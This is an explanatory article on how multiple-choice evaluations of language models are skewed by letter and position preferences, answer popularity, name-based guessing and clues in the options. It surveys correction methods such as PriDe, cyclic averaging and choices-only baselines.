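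The result is less clear for other models. Removing the letters reduced the spread only from 8.5 to 7.0 points for llama-30B and raised it from 7.5 to 9.6 for llama-2-13B, possibly because the two preferences had partly cancelled each other out. Without the letters, Zheng and colleagues also had to score the full text of each option for the open models, so some of the change in the spread may come from the new scoring method. Accuracy on MMLU dropped by two points on average across all 20 models when the letters were removed.

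Some researchers have concluded that models favor certain options mainly because of token bias, and that position bias is real but irregular. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes the direction of the bias as disputed. Some researchers have found a preference for A that persists when the options are in random order, while others have found a preference for the last option. Even models trained on the same data don't share a pattern, so evaluators have to measure each model's preference.

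### Averaging over orders

An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can cancel both preferences by asking each question several times. In cyclic averaging, the letters stay in order, each option text moves up one place with each new prompt, and the top one moves to the bottom. With four options, every text has appeared once beside every letter after four prompts. The evaluator then averages each text's probability over the four prompts and takes the text with the highest average as the model's answer.

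Take the question about the Earth's core, whose answer is iron. Suppose a model without any letter preference would give basalt 20%, iron 50%, magma 20% and quartz 10%. Suppose also that this model favours A, with letter weights of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and that its output is the product of the two, rescaled to add up to 100%. The four prompts then give:

| Order of the texts, A to D | Basalt | Iron | Magma | Quartz |
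|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basalt, iron, magma, quartz | 48% | 40% | 8% | 4% |
| Iron, magma, quartz, basalt | 5% | 81% | 11% | 3% |
| Magma, quartz, basalt, iron | 10% | 24% | 57% | 10% |
| Quartz, basalt, iron, magma | 24% | 29% | 12% | 35% |
| Average | 22% | 44% | 22% | 13% |

The model chooses A in all four orders, and A is a different option each time, so a majority vote would be a four-way tie. The averaged probability is still clearly highest for iron, the right answer. With only the original order, the evaluator would have recorded basalt and missed the model's preference for iron.

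Cyclic averaging takes four times as much computation on a four-option test, and using all 24 possible orders would take 24 times as much. Across the 20 models in the 2023 study, cyclic averaging raised accuracy on MMLU by an average of 4.9 points and reduced the spread of recalls by 8.7 points. Part of the accuracy gain is probably unrelated to letters, because averaging several answers from the same model tends to smooth out other errors too. Zheng and colleagues compare this to combining several expert models.

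### Estimating the letter prior

Their own method, PriDe, is cheaper. It assumes, as in the example above, that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a prior for the letter times a preference for the text beside it. The evaluator asks a small sample of questions in all four cyclic orders, and for each letter averages the logarithm of its probability over the four prompts. Since each text has stood beside each letter exactly once, the texts contribute the same amount to every letter's average. Exponentiating the averages and rescaling them to add up to 1 leaves only the prior:

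prior(letter) ∝ exp(average of log P(letter) over the orders).

In the example, this recovers the weights of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The evaluator averages the priors from the sample, then asks each remaining question only once and divides each letter's probability by its prior. In the first row of the table, dividing 48%, 40%, 8% and 4% by these priors gives 0.8, 2, 0.8 and 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 20%, 50%, 20% and 10%, so iron has the highest probability.

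If 5% of the questions go through all four orders, the test takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 times as much computation as an ordinary one. With this amount of computation, PriDe reduced the spread for llama-30B from 8.5 to 3.6 points, close to the 3.2 points that cyclic averaging achieved. Accuracy rose only to 54.0%, compared with 57.2% for cyclic averaging. PriDe needs no answer key, and a prior from one subject works reasonably well on others, though accuracy can fall slightly when the subjects differ greatly.

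These corrections change many individual answers. Per 1,000 MMLU questions, cyclic averaging changed llama-30B's answer on about 246. Roughly 100 went from wrong to right, 60 from right to wrong, and 86 from one wrong option to another. PriDe changed about 118 answers, 37 from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. Some of the answers that became wrong had presumably been lucky guesses, and others may have reflected facts the model knew.

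Neither method eliminates lucky hits. In the running example with a balanced key, a perfect correction would still leave about 150 of them, spread evenly over the letters. On the test where A is the answer to 40% of the unknown questions, it would reduce lucky hits from 240 to about 150. The model would still guess based on the text of the options, and any preference for a familiar or popular answer would remain.

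### Remedies for models that return only text

For hosted models that don't reveal option probabilities, *GYROval* concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy. The system in *PageRecall* answered each question with the options in three orders (original, reversed and rotated) and took the majority answer. On a small development set, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only two answers changed. A vote can also end in a tie, as it would for the Earth's core question. Accepting an answer only if it is right in every order is stricter but has its own drawbacks.

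To counter a model's position preferences, Jeong and colleagues first send it thousands of prompts with no meaningful content and record which answer positions it picks. They then put correct answers in each position with a probability inversely proportional to how often the model picked it. When they put correct answers only in positions that Claude 3 Haiku rarely chose, its MMLU score fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

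The inverse arrangement overcorrects for the model's preferences. Jeong and colleagues say it makes the lucky-rate equal to one divided by the number of options, but they prove only that the rate can't be higher. With preferences of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the rate is about 19%. The model in the running example would get 115 lucky hits instead of 150, so an evaluator using the usual formula would estimate 353 known answers instead of 400. A balanced key gives exactly 25%, and it doesn't require measuring the model's preferences. The inverse arrangement also assumes that the model has the same preferences on real questions as on empty prompts.

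In *ABCD* (February 2026), Nowak, Cadet and Chin replace the option letters with identical dashes and tell the model to end its reply by repeating its chosen option in full. A small embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, then compares the reply with each option and records the closest one. The protocol needs only one request per question and no probabilities, so it is an alternative to reordering the options for hosted models. In a timing test with one model, it took about 3% longer than the standard format.

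Across 13 open models and five benchmarks, the variance in accuracy when the correct answer moved between positions fell to about a third of its usual value. But Llama-3.1-8B and one Qwen3 model showed almost no benefit overall, and the average reduction was only 1% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

The figure of one third also mixes letter preferences with the effect of copying answers from the worked examples in the prompt. On four of the five benchmarks, Nowak and colleagues moved the right answers in both the examples and the test, so a model could score well by repeating the letter it had just seen. They showed this with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words. Models scored around 25% in the original order, but some scored above 95% when all the example and test answers moved to the same letter. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, they left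 the examples alone. The variance there fell to about half, which is a better guide to letter and position preferences.

Replacing the option letters with dashes can't remove a preference for the first or last place, because the options still form a list. Matching the model's answer to an option might also confuse options that differ only by a number or a "not".

### How large the preferences are now

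Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test in October 2026 on eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. They reported the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of the four places. For llama-30B in 2023 it was 27 points. For five of the newer models, without their extended thinking modes, the gaps on the English MMLU were:

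| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning after five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The smallest model was much more biased than the rest, but Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-8B when both answered directly. Reasoning had a more consistent effect than size. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt narrowed the gap for six of the eight models, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1.6 to 3.4. Worked examples were risky for small models. With them, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to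 B.

A model can show a small gap in accuracy between letters and still guess unevenly. Under the know-or-guess assumptions, the gap is (1 − k) times the difference between how often the model guesses its most and least preferred letters, where k is the share of answers it knows. If a model knows 90% of the answers, a gap of 3.6 points could mean that it chooses one letter 36 points more often than another on the remaining 10%. A strong model's few lucky guesses could therefore still cluster at one letter.

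The preferences are also larger in some languages other than English, even with step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap shrank further in its thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers, but this takes considerably more computation.

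A model's answers can be unstable even when it has no letter preference. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test, which measures reasoning more than factual knowledge. None of the eight reasoning models showed a significant change in accuracy or a significant preference for particular letters. Yet two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, went from right to wrong or wrong to right on 25–30% of the questions, compared with 0.5–6.2% for the larger ones. The 7-billion model got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 only after shuffling, so the changes nearly cancelled out in its total score. Shuffling may not have caused all of these changes, since the small models often gave different answers when Ku repeated a question unchanged.

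Small open models remain the most exposed to these preferences because they know fewer answers and so guess more often. They are common in interpretability research because they are much cheaper to run and because reading activations requires access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the strongest models rarely give to outsiders. Researchers also tend to read the most probable letter straight after the question, without any reasoning, and Qwen3-1.7B had gaps of 15 and 57 points in that format. Anyone building labels this way should balance the correct answers across the letters, report the recall of each letter, and be cautious about worked examples.

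### Choosing the content before the letter

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* suggests where a letter preference might enter a model's internal processing. It tests Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on easy school science questions and on a simple task of copying a colour from the prompt, using probes trained to predict the winning option from the activations at several points. Right after the last option, probes could identify the winner from the middle layers, but at the tokens just before the answer they could do so only from later layers.

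To test whether the probes were detecting a text or a letter, the researchers reassigned the letters but kept the texts in the same order. After the last option, the signal still identified the position of the winning text but no longer the correct letter. Close to the answer, it identified the new letter. They conclude that the models first choose a text by its content and then bind it to a letter.

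They also copied parts of the activations from one prompt into an altered version of it, to see which signals control the output. Copying the winner signal right after the options had almost no effect on the letter the model produced, but copying it at the last token before the answer had a strong effect. The early signal can be read from the activations, but copying it alone doesn't determine the answer.

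The study did not evaluate position bias, so it leaves untested the plausible idea that position bias affects which text the model selects and token bias affects the later binding of that text to a letter. It covers two small models and one prompt format. The science questions are easy enough that the models probably knew most of the answers, so the probes show little about what happens when a model guesses.

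If the two-stage account is right, a preference for A could make the model output A, the letter for basalt, after it has selected iron. The question would then be wrongly labelled "not known".

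## Correct answers that follow from popularity

A model that doesn't favor any option letter can still guess from the text of the options. If asked where an obscure English painter was born, it can do well by choosing London, because many English painters were born there. A preference for London that doesn't depend on the painter is an answer prior. When the popular answer is also the right one, this prior leads the model to answer correctly by luck, regardless of the order of the options.

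### Why a model without the fact falls back on base rates

Training rewards a language model for putting high probability on the token that comes next. Suppose the training text gives the birthplaces of many people whom the model can't tell apart, and place i comes up with frequency f_i. If the model gives that place probability p_i, its average loss is

loss = −Σ f_i log p_i,

which is smallest when every p_i equals f_i. Without knowledge of individuals, a model can do no better than reproduce the frequencies.

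In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial biographies that listed each person's birthplace, university, employer and three other attributes. The models first learned how common each value was. Their performance then stayed at that level, the "no knowledge baseline", for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. They learned which person went with which value only after that period.

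A model at this baseline is well calibrated, but an evaluator who records only its most probable answer loses that information. Suppose that, among painters the model doesn't know, 50% come from London, 20% from Leeds, 20% from York and 10% from Hull, and that the model's probabilities match. Its most probable answer would always be London, which would be right 50% of the time, while an answer drawn at random from its probabilities would be right 34% of the time.

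Real models don't stay this well calibrated. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their models began to learn about individuals, the models also became overconfident about people not in the training data. A model's guess about an unfamiliar person may therefore be confident and differ from the base rate.

An evaluator also cannot infer a model's prior over answers from word frequencies. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories and, separately, to pick any word. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees. A single answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 cases, but the favorite was the answer most frequent in general use in only 14. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of the 828 answers for vegetables. The models were making free choices, not answering factual questions, so the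 results are only indirect evidence about guessing. They suggest that evaluators should measure the prior on the model itself, and that agreement between models is weak evidence of knowledge, since models may share a default answer.

### How popular answers defeat the usual correction

In the running example, the model knows 400 answers and guesses on 600. Suppose it now always picks the most popular option when guessing, and that this option is right half the time. It gets 300 lucky hits instead of 150, and its accuracy is 0.70. The formula with g = 0.25 gives

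k = (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60,

although the true known share is 0.40. The evaluator would estimate 100 lucky hits, or 14% of the correct answers, when there are 300, or 43%.

The right answer is often the most popular option because of how people write tests. In a test on painters' birthplaces, London is often the right answer because many painters were born there. If the test writer picks distractors uniformly at random from a list of cities, most of them will be places where fewer painters were born. Deliberately using famous places as distractors can cause the opposite error, where the formula gives too low a count of known answers.

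### Predictions with and without the subject

The idea that models make educated guesses about facts comes largely from *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021). They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, on LAMA, a set of sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in ____." LAMA covers 41 relations, including birthplace and citizenship, and a few answers dominate many of them. Cao and colleagues built a second set, WIKI-UNI, which has the same relations but makes every answer equally common within its relation.

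On average, the five most common answers to a relation were correct for 48% of its questions in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT gave its five most common predictions for 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI. Its predictions had barely adapted to the different facts, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Some of that fall may instead be because BERT knows fewer facts with rare answers.

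The more direct test was to blank out the subject as well, so that the prompt stated only that somebody was born somewhere. In more than half of the relations, the resulting distribution of answers correlated above 0.6 with BERT's predictions for real subjects. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", in which the wording of the prompt supplies a distribution and the subject moderately shifts it. However, the correlation is calculated over a whole relation, so it can't identify which individual answers were guesses.

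They also showed that a prompt can score higher even when it asks about the wrong fact. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, BERT's accuracy was 11% with the prompt "x used to work in y" and 40% with "x was born in y". BERT's default answers to the second prompt were closer to the answers in LAMA.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, measured how often BERT's prior alone gives the correct answer. For each relation, they found the answer BERT favored when the prompt had no subject, and used it for every question. On LAMA, this scored 5.2% with hand-written prompts, compared with 37.1% when BERT was given the subject. With prompts optimized by training, it scored 16.5%, compared with 49.4%. On WIKI-UNI, it always scored below 2%. These figures don't include guesses based on the subject's name, which can differ from person to person.

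An answer prior can also hide what a model knows. When the subject was removed from one of these prompts about religion, BERT gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%, and it chose the same word for Albanians. Xu and colleagues subtracted the activations for the subjectless prompt from those for the full one, and the answer changed to "Muslim", which the test counts as correct. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports a related effect in newer models asked, for example, which of two rivers is longer. The models often contradicted the lengths they gave, partly because they favored the more popular name. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their numbers when these were more reliable, but models with 7–8 billion did not. Step-by-step reasoning made all of them rely more on their numbers.

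### What a name gives away

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) describes a quiz contestant who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but says Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. BERT gave the same answers for both actors.

Two filters were applied to LAMA to see how much of BERT's score came from names. The first removed questions whose answer was part of the subject's name, such as the maker of the Apple Watch. The second applied to questions about people. BERT was asked in which language, city or country each part of the person's name was common, and the question was removed if the right answer was among BERT's top three replies. This second filter removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

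BERT's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2% on the remaining questions. A version of BERT that received a numerical code for each subject instead of its name fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. Most of BERT's loss therefore probably came from losing helpful names rather than from the remaining questions being harder.

Names remain informative for newer models. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) compared ways of predicting which of 99 nationalities a person has from their name alone. A simple classifier that used only short sequences of letters was right 48% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini was right 76% of the time. Some of GPT-4.1 mini's correct answers may have come from information about the person in its training data, but the classifier had learned only from other people's names. The classifier also picked the right continent out of six for 77% of people. If the four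 options in a nationality question each come from a different continent, a model that has nothing but the person's name to go on could have a guess rate of about three quarters.

However, *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found no systematic evidence that real names biased answers to prompts that refer to a subject indirectly, through context. It used a limited set of common names. Names may matter less when the context contains other information, which an ordinary test question about an obscure person usually lacks.

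### PRISM and the four ways of completing a fact

Researchers who study how models recall facts have often selected examples by correctness alone. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed PRISM, a method for building separate sets of examples, to avoid this. It asks three questions about each prediction:

1. Does the model complete a fact, or does it just continue the text?
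2. Is the prediction confident? It counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the query.
3. Does it rest on the exact fact, or on a heuristic such as a name or a popular answer?

The answers define four scenarios, here with examples from GPT-2 XL:

| Scenario | Completes a fact | Confident | Rests on a heuristic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modeling | No | – | – | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" |
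| Guesswork | Yes | No | – | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (it was Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
| Exact fact recall | Yes | Yes | No | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

Saynova and colleagues used invented subjects, such as Serok Nuvrome, for the heuristics scenario because a model can't have memorized facts about them. For exact recall, they required a correct answer, a subject with more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views, and no sign of any of three heuristics. They counted it as a sign if the answer overlapped with the subject's name, if the model gave the same answer when asked where the name is common, or if the answer stayed in the model's top ten when "he", "she" or "it" replaced the subject.

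They then audited 1,209 correct predictions by GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, a dataset widely used in research on factual recall. The filters flagged 510 as likely to rest on heuristics: 335 for the prompt, 155 for the name and 20 for both. Separately, 365 had subjects with so few page views that the model was unlikely to have memorized the fact. In total, 703 predictions failed at least one check, including 172 that failed both. The number that passed both was 478, or 40%, and some of those may be guesses, because CounterFact has one wording per fact.

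A filter shows that a heuristic could have produced an answer, but the model may also know a fact that matches the popular guess, so the 703 answers were not necessarily lucky. Page views are only a rough guide to what a model has memorized. The filters also miss cases. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects that triggered no filter, including one that linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy.

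### Causal tracing of recall, heuristics and guesswork

Saynova and colleagues tested whether the scenarios look different inside the model with causal tracing, a method for finding which internal states matter to a prediction. The researcher first runs the prompt normally and records the probability of the answer. A second run adds noise to the subject's tokens, which usually lowers that probability. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, each time restoring the state at one token and layer (or a few neighboring layers) to its normal value. The effect of that state is

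(P_restored − P_noisy) / |P_clean − P_noisy|,

the share of the lost probability that returns.

For exact recall, the effect peaked in the middle layers at the last token of the subject and came from the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Earlier researchers had interpreted this peak as the place where a model retrieves a stored fact. For guesswork, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most, as they did for generic text. No location was decisive for heuristics recall, although the subject's last token mattered more than it did for generic text. Results from the two Llama 2 models in the study supported the same conclusions.

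In a mix of about equal parts recall, heuristics and guesswork, the average again showed the recall pattern, even though two thirds of the examples weren't recall. An interpretability result averaged over all of a model's correct answers could therefore hide a large number of guesses.

A second method blocked information from passing directly from the subject to the final token. This reduced the probability of the answer by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. It had little effect on heuristics recall, which is surprising for guesses based on names. Saynova and colleagues say those results need deeper analysis.

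They also trained a small neural network, which identified the scenario from the tracing results 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. That is encouraging for activation readers, but the network may have learned to recognize familiar subjects, because the recall examples had fairly well-known subjects and the heuristics examples all had invented ones. A harder test would use a familiar person whose birthplace the model doesn't know but guesses from the name.

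GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 are very old, and there seems to be no direct replication on newer models. The closest study is *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which applied causal tracing to models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar early MLP pattern. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the early attention modules, which move information between tokens, mattered more. The study used 100 facts that each model had predicted correctly but didn't separate recall from guesses, so some of the pattern could come from guesses. Evaluators shouldn't use a recall pattern found in one family to label answers from another.

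### Testing whether the answer depends on the subject

Suppose a model is asked where an obscure Polish engineer was born, and the options are Warsaw, Lima, Oslo and Hanoi. The model answers Warsaw, which is correct.

The evaluator first removes the engineer's name and asks where "this engineer" was born. If the model still chooses Warsaw, its prior was enough to produce the answer. If it chooses Oslo, the question passes this check, although the model may have inferred the original answer from the engineer's Polish name. The evaluator then replaces the engineer with invented people of the same type, here engineers with Polish names, after checking that they don't exist. Using several names is better because a model may give a confident but arbitrary answer about a single unfamiliar person. If the model keeps choosing Warsaw, the evaluator drops or flags the question.

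The third step is to match the distractors for popularity. With Kraków, Łódź and Wrocław as the other options, a Polish name no longer singles out one option, but the model may still favor Warsaw. The match is good when the model spreads its answers about evenly over the four options for invented Polish engineers. Such a match is often possible for someone born in a moderately popular town. For Warsaw, there may be no equally popular Polish city, and the evaluator can only flag the question. Because the match depends on the model's own answers, each new model may need different distractors.

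Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used a filter of this kind when testing 41 newer models. Their questions combine two facts, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year an actress was born. They excluded questions that a model might answer without considering the subject, and questions whose subject and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. By their analysis, 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to shortcuts. The document filter wouldn't suit a test of single facts, because a model normally learns a person's birthplace from text that mentions both the person and the place.

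Dropping the questions a model answers correctly without the subject can also discard facts it knows. Suppose the popular option is right on half of the 400 known questions and half of the 600 unknown ones. Removing the subject then flags 500 questions, 300 that the model guessed correctly and 200 that it knew. The other 500 contain 200 correct answers, all to known questions, so the evaluator removes the lucky guesses but loses half the known facts.

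Accuracy on the remaining questions is 200 out of 500, or 40%, which equals the share of facts the model actually knows. The two match only if the model knows facts with popular answers as often as other facts, and if it always follows the prior when it guesses. A model that guesses evenly among the options would still get some of the remaining questions right by chance.

Evaluators can also use invented subjects to estimate the guess rate without dropping any questions. They ask each question with, say, ten invented names and count how often the model picks the option that was right for the real person. If the average is 0.50, the formula gives (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40, which is the correct share of questions whose answers the model knows. This assumes that the model answers questions about a real person it doesn't know as it would for an invented one.

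Comparing probabilities on individual questions can keep some known facts from being discarded. If the model gives Warsaw a probability of 60% with invented names and 62% with the real one, the real name has added almost nothing. If the probability with the real name is 98%, the model probably has some information about the engineer, although a later check may be needed. None of these tests removes clues that come from the set of options.

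### Whether inference from a name counts as knowledge

One objection is that a model which infers a Polish birthplace from a Polish name is using knowledge, and that people do the same. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) agree that a good model should make an educated guess when a fact wasn't in its training data, such as guessing from Enrico Fermi's name that he was born in Rome. But they object to the same shortcut when the fact was in the training data, as it was for the Wikipedia-based facts they tested.

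Whether the inference should count depends on which claim the label has to support. If the claim is that the model will answer this question correctly, the source of the answer doesn't matter. If the claim is that the model can infer origins from names, invented people are the best test, and a correct answer about a real person adds little evidence. But if the claim is that the model has learned where this engineer was born, the inference isn't enough, because it would have produced the same answer for an engineer with a similar name born in Lima. BERT's reliance on names had this problem, giving the right answer for Marais but the wrong one for Ceccaldi.

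Labels for grading an activation reader usually have to support the last claim, because the reader reports what the model represents about a particular subject. An evaluator can give inferable answers a separate label instead of calling them "not known". Many current models have surely learned where Fermi was born, but they would still fail the invented-name test if they also chose Rome for other Italian physicists.

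## Correct answers worked out from the options

Even a model with no bias toward particular letters or answers can get a question right without having learned the fact it tests, because the options may contain clues to the answer. Evaluators look for these clues by measuring choices-only accuracy, the accuracy of a model that is given the options but not the question. With four options, no clues and a balanced answer key, it should be about 25%.

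### Clues in the options

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) discusses a school science question about which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown only these options and chose the car engine, reasoning that the others belong in a kitchen. That is correct, because an engine burns fuel. If the question had asked which object keeps food cold, the same reasoning would have led to the same answer, which would have been wrong.

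They then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer. This time Gemini identified the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong. The fix follows an old rule of test writing that all the options should be of the same kind.

Length and style can also make the correct option stand out. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reprints a ten-option biology question from MMLU-Pro on which cell components bacteria lack. Nine options list three components each, and the correct one lists six. In a chemistry question about a change in entropy, nine options are in J/K and the correct one is 0, with no unit.

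Some distractors are false whatever the question is. In one example of written reasoning that Balepur and colleagues collected, the model rules out an option describing a food chain because spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice. Each distractor that a model can rule out this way raises its chance of guessing correctly.

A model can also work out the missing question from the options. Given only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model tried several ways of grouping them, inferred that a teacher would most likely ask which resource is renewable, and correctly chose trees. Unlike the kitchen case, this one requires the knowledge being tested, that trees are renewable and the other options are not.

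### How often the options are enough

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the answer options without the questions from ARC (grade-school science), MMLU and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text). The prompts included 5 to 25 worked examples, also without questions. The baseline was the score from always choosing the most common letter in the answer key. Accuracy was significantly above this baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. LLaMA-2 70B did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline.

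They also tested whether memorization explained these scores. They showed models the question with four copies of the right answer, with four blank options, or with no options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Almost no result was above the baseline, so exact memorization is an unlikely explanation, though a model could still remember the text of an answer without its letter.

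To test whether models could find the right answer by considering each option separately, the researchers had three of the models judge each option alone as true or false. A model scored 1/n if it accepted n options including the right one, 0 if it accepted only wrong options, and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than when the models saw all four options together, so the models were probably comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models scored higher when they judged each option alone.

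A prompted model may not notice every clue. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone. They used a test's own training questions if it had any, and otherwise trained on half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half. The last column below applies the usual correction for chance:

| Test | Options | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Adjusted for chance |
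|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Two of these tests are repaired versions of earlier ones. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, originally had several wrong options per question, and Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that picking the odd one out often gave the correct answer. Its makers responded with a version that has only one wrong option. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, made partly because models could do well on HellaSwag without the question. Prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag, but the trained classifier scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

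Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues trained it, but 23% when they only prompted it. The trained score is thus a better measure of how many clues a test contains, and the prompted score is probably closer to what an ordinary model gains from them.

In the running example, suppose the model does as well as the trained classifier on the 600 questions it can't answer. On a four-option test with as many clues as MMLU, it would get 234 lucky hits instead of the 150 expected from blind guessing. On a ten-option test like MMLU-Pro, it would get 246 instead of 60. Its accuracy on that test would be 64.6%, and the formula with g = 0.10 would give 607 known answers instead of 400. Even at the prompted score of 23%, the model would get 138 lucky hits.

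### Why extra options can add clues

Going from four options to ten did not make correct answers much rarer for the trained classifier, though it should make lucky guesses much rarer. This is probably because MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional distractors, while the right answers came from existing questions. Phrasing typical of GPT-4 Turbo therefore marks an option as wrong.

If a classifier could recognize all six added distractors, only the original four options would remain, and the clues among those would let it score roughly 39%, as it did on MMLU. Its actual score of 41% is close to this, but the match may be a coincidence, since MMLU-Pro also removed questions that most models answered correctly. HellaSwag has the same weakness, because people wrote its right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones.

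Having a model write the whole item doesn't solve the problem either. Chandak and colleagues trained their classifier on an imitation of MMLU in which a model had written the questions and all the options, and the classifier reached 61% accuracy.

Flawed distractors added to a test can also hide knowledge. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues used language models to check items against 19 rules for writing tests. They found an implausible distractor in 7% of MMLU items and 17% of MMLU-Pro items, and more than one correct option in 10% of MMLU items and 22% of MMLU-Pro items. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key gives "zero", but "does not change" is also an option. A model that knows the fact and picks "does not change" gets the label "not known".

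### Choosing the least incorrect option

A model can also answer correctly by judging one option slightly better than the other three, without rejecting those three. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined this in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. They took questions from MMLU and a medical test and kept only those that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options. Many evaluators would consider such answers reliable.

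One study turned each option into a separate yes-or-no question. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o accepted the right option 95% of the time but rejected wrong ones only 73% of the time. LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options and rejected 42% of the wrong ones. If GPT-4o's answers on the three wrong options were independent, it would reject all three on only about 39% of the questions it had answered correctly whatever order the options were in.

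Next they replaced the right option with "None of the above". GPT-4o chose it 60% of the time and LLaMA 3 70B 23%. In another version they replaced the right option with meaningless symbols and allowed the reply "no answer", which GPT-4o gave on about 60% of the items. On the rest it picked a distractor.

Wang and colleagues also report that the models' confidence in the best wrong option was 84–99% of their confidence in the right one. But they averaged confidence in wrong options only over cases where the model had accepted one, so the figure exaggerates how close the two usually are. The models may also tend to answer "yes" regardless of the option. By Gekhman and colleagues' definition, a model fully knows a fact if it ranks the right answer above every plausible wrong one, even if it would accept some of the wrong ones when judging each separately.

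Choosing the least incorrect option is therefore not always luck, but it is when the distractors are so weak that a vague idea is enough to rank them. A model that has learned only that a singer recorded jazz can rank a jazz record label above three classical ones, whatever order the options appear in, but it would fail if all four were jazz labels.

### Whether choices-only success is a flaw

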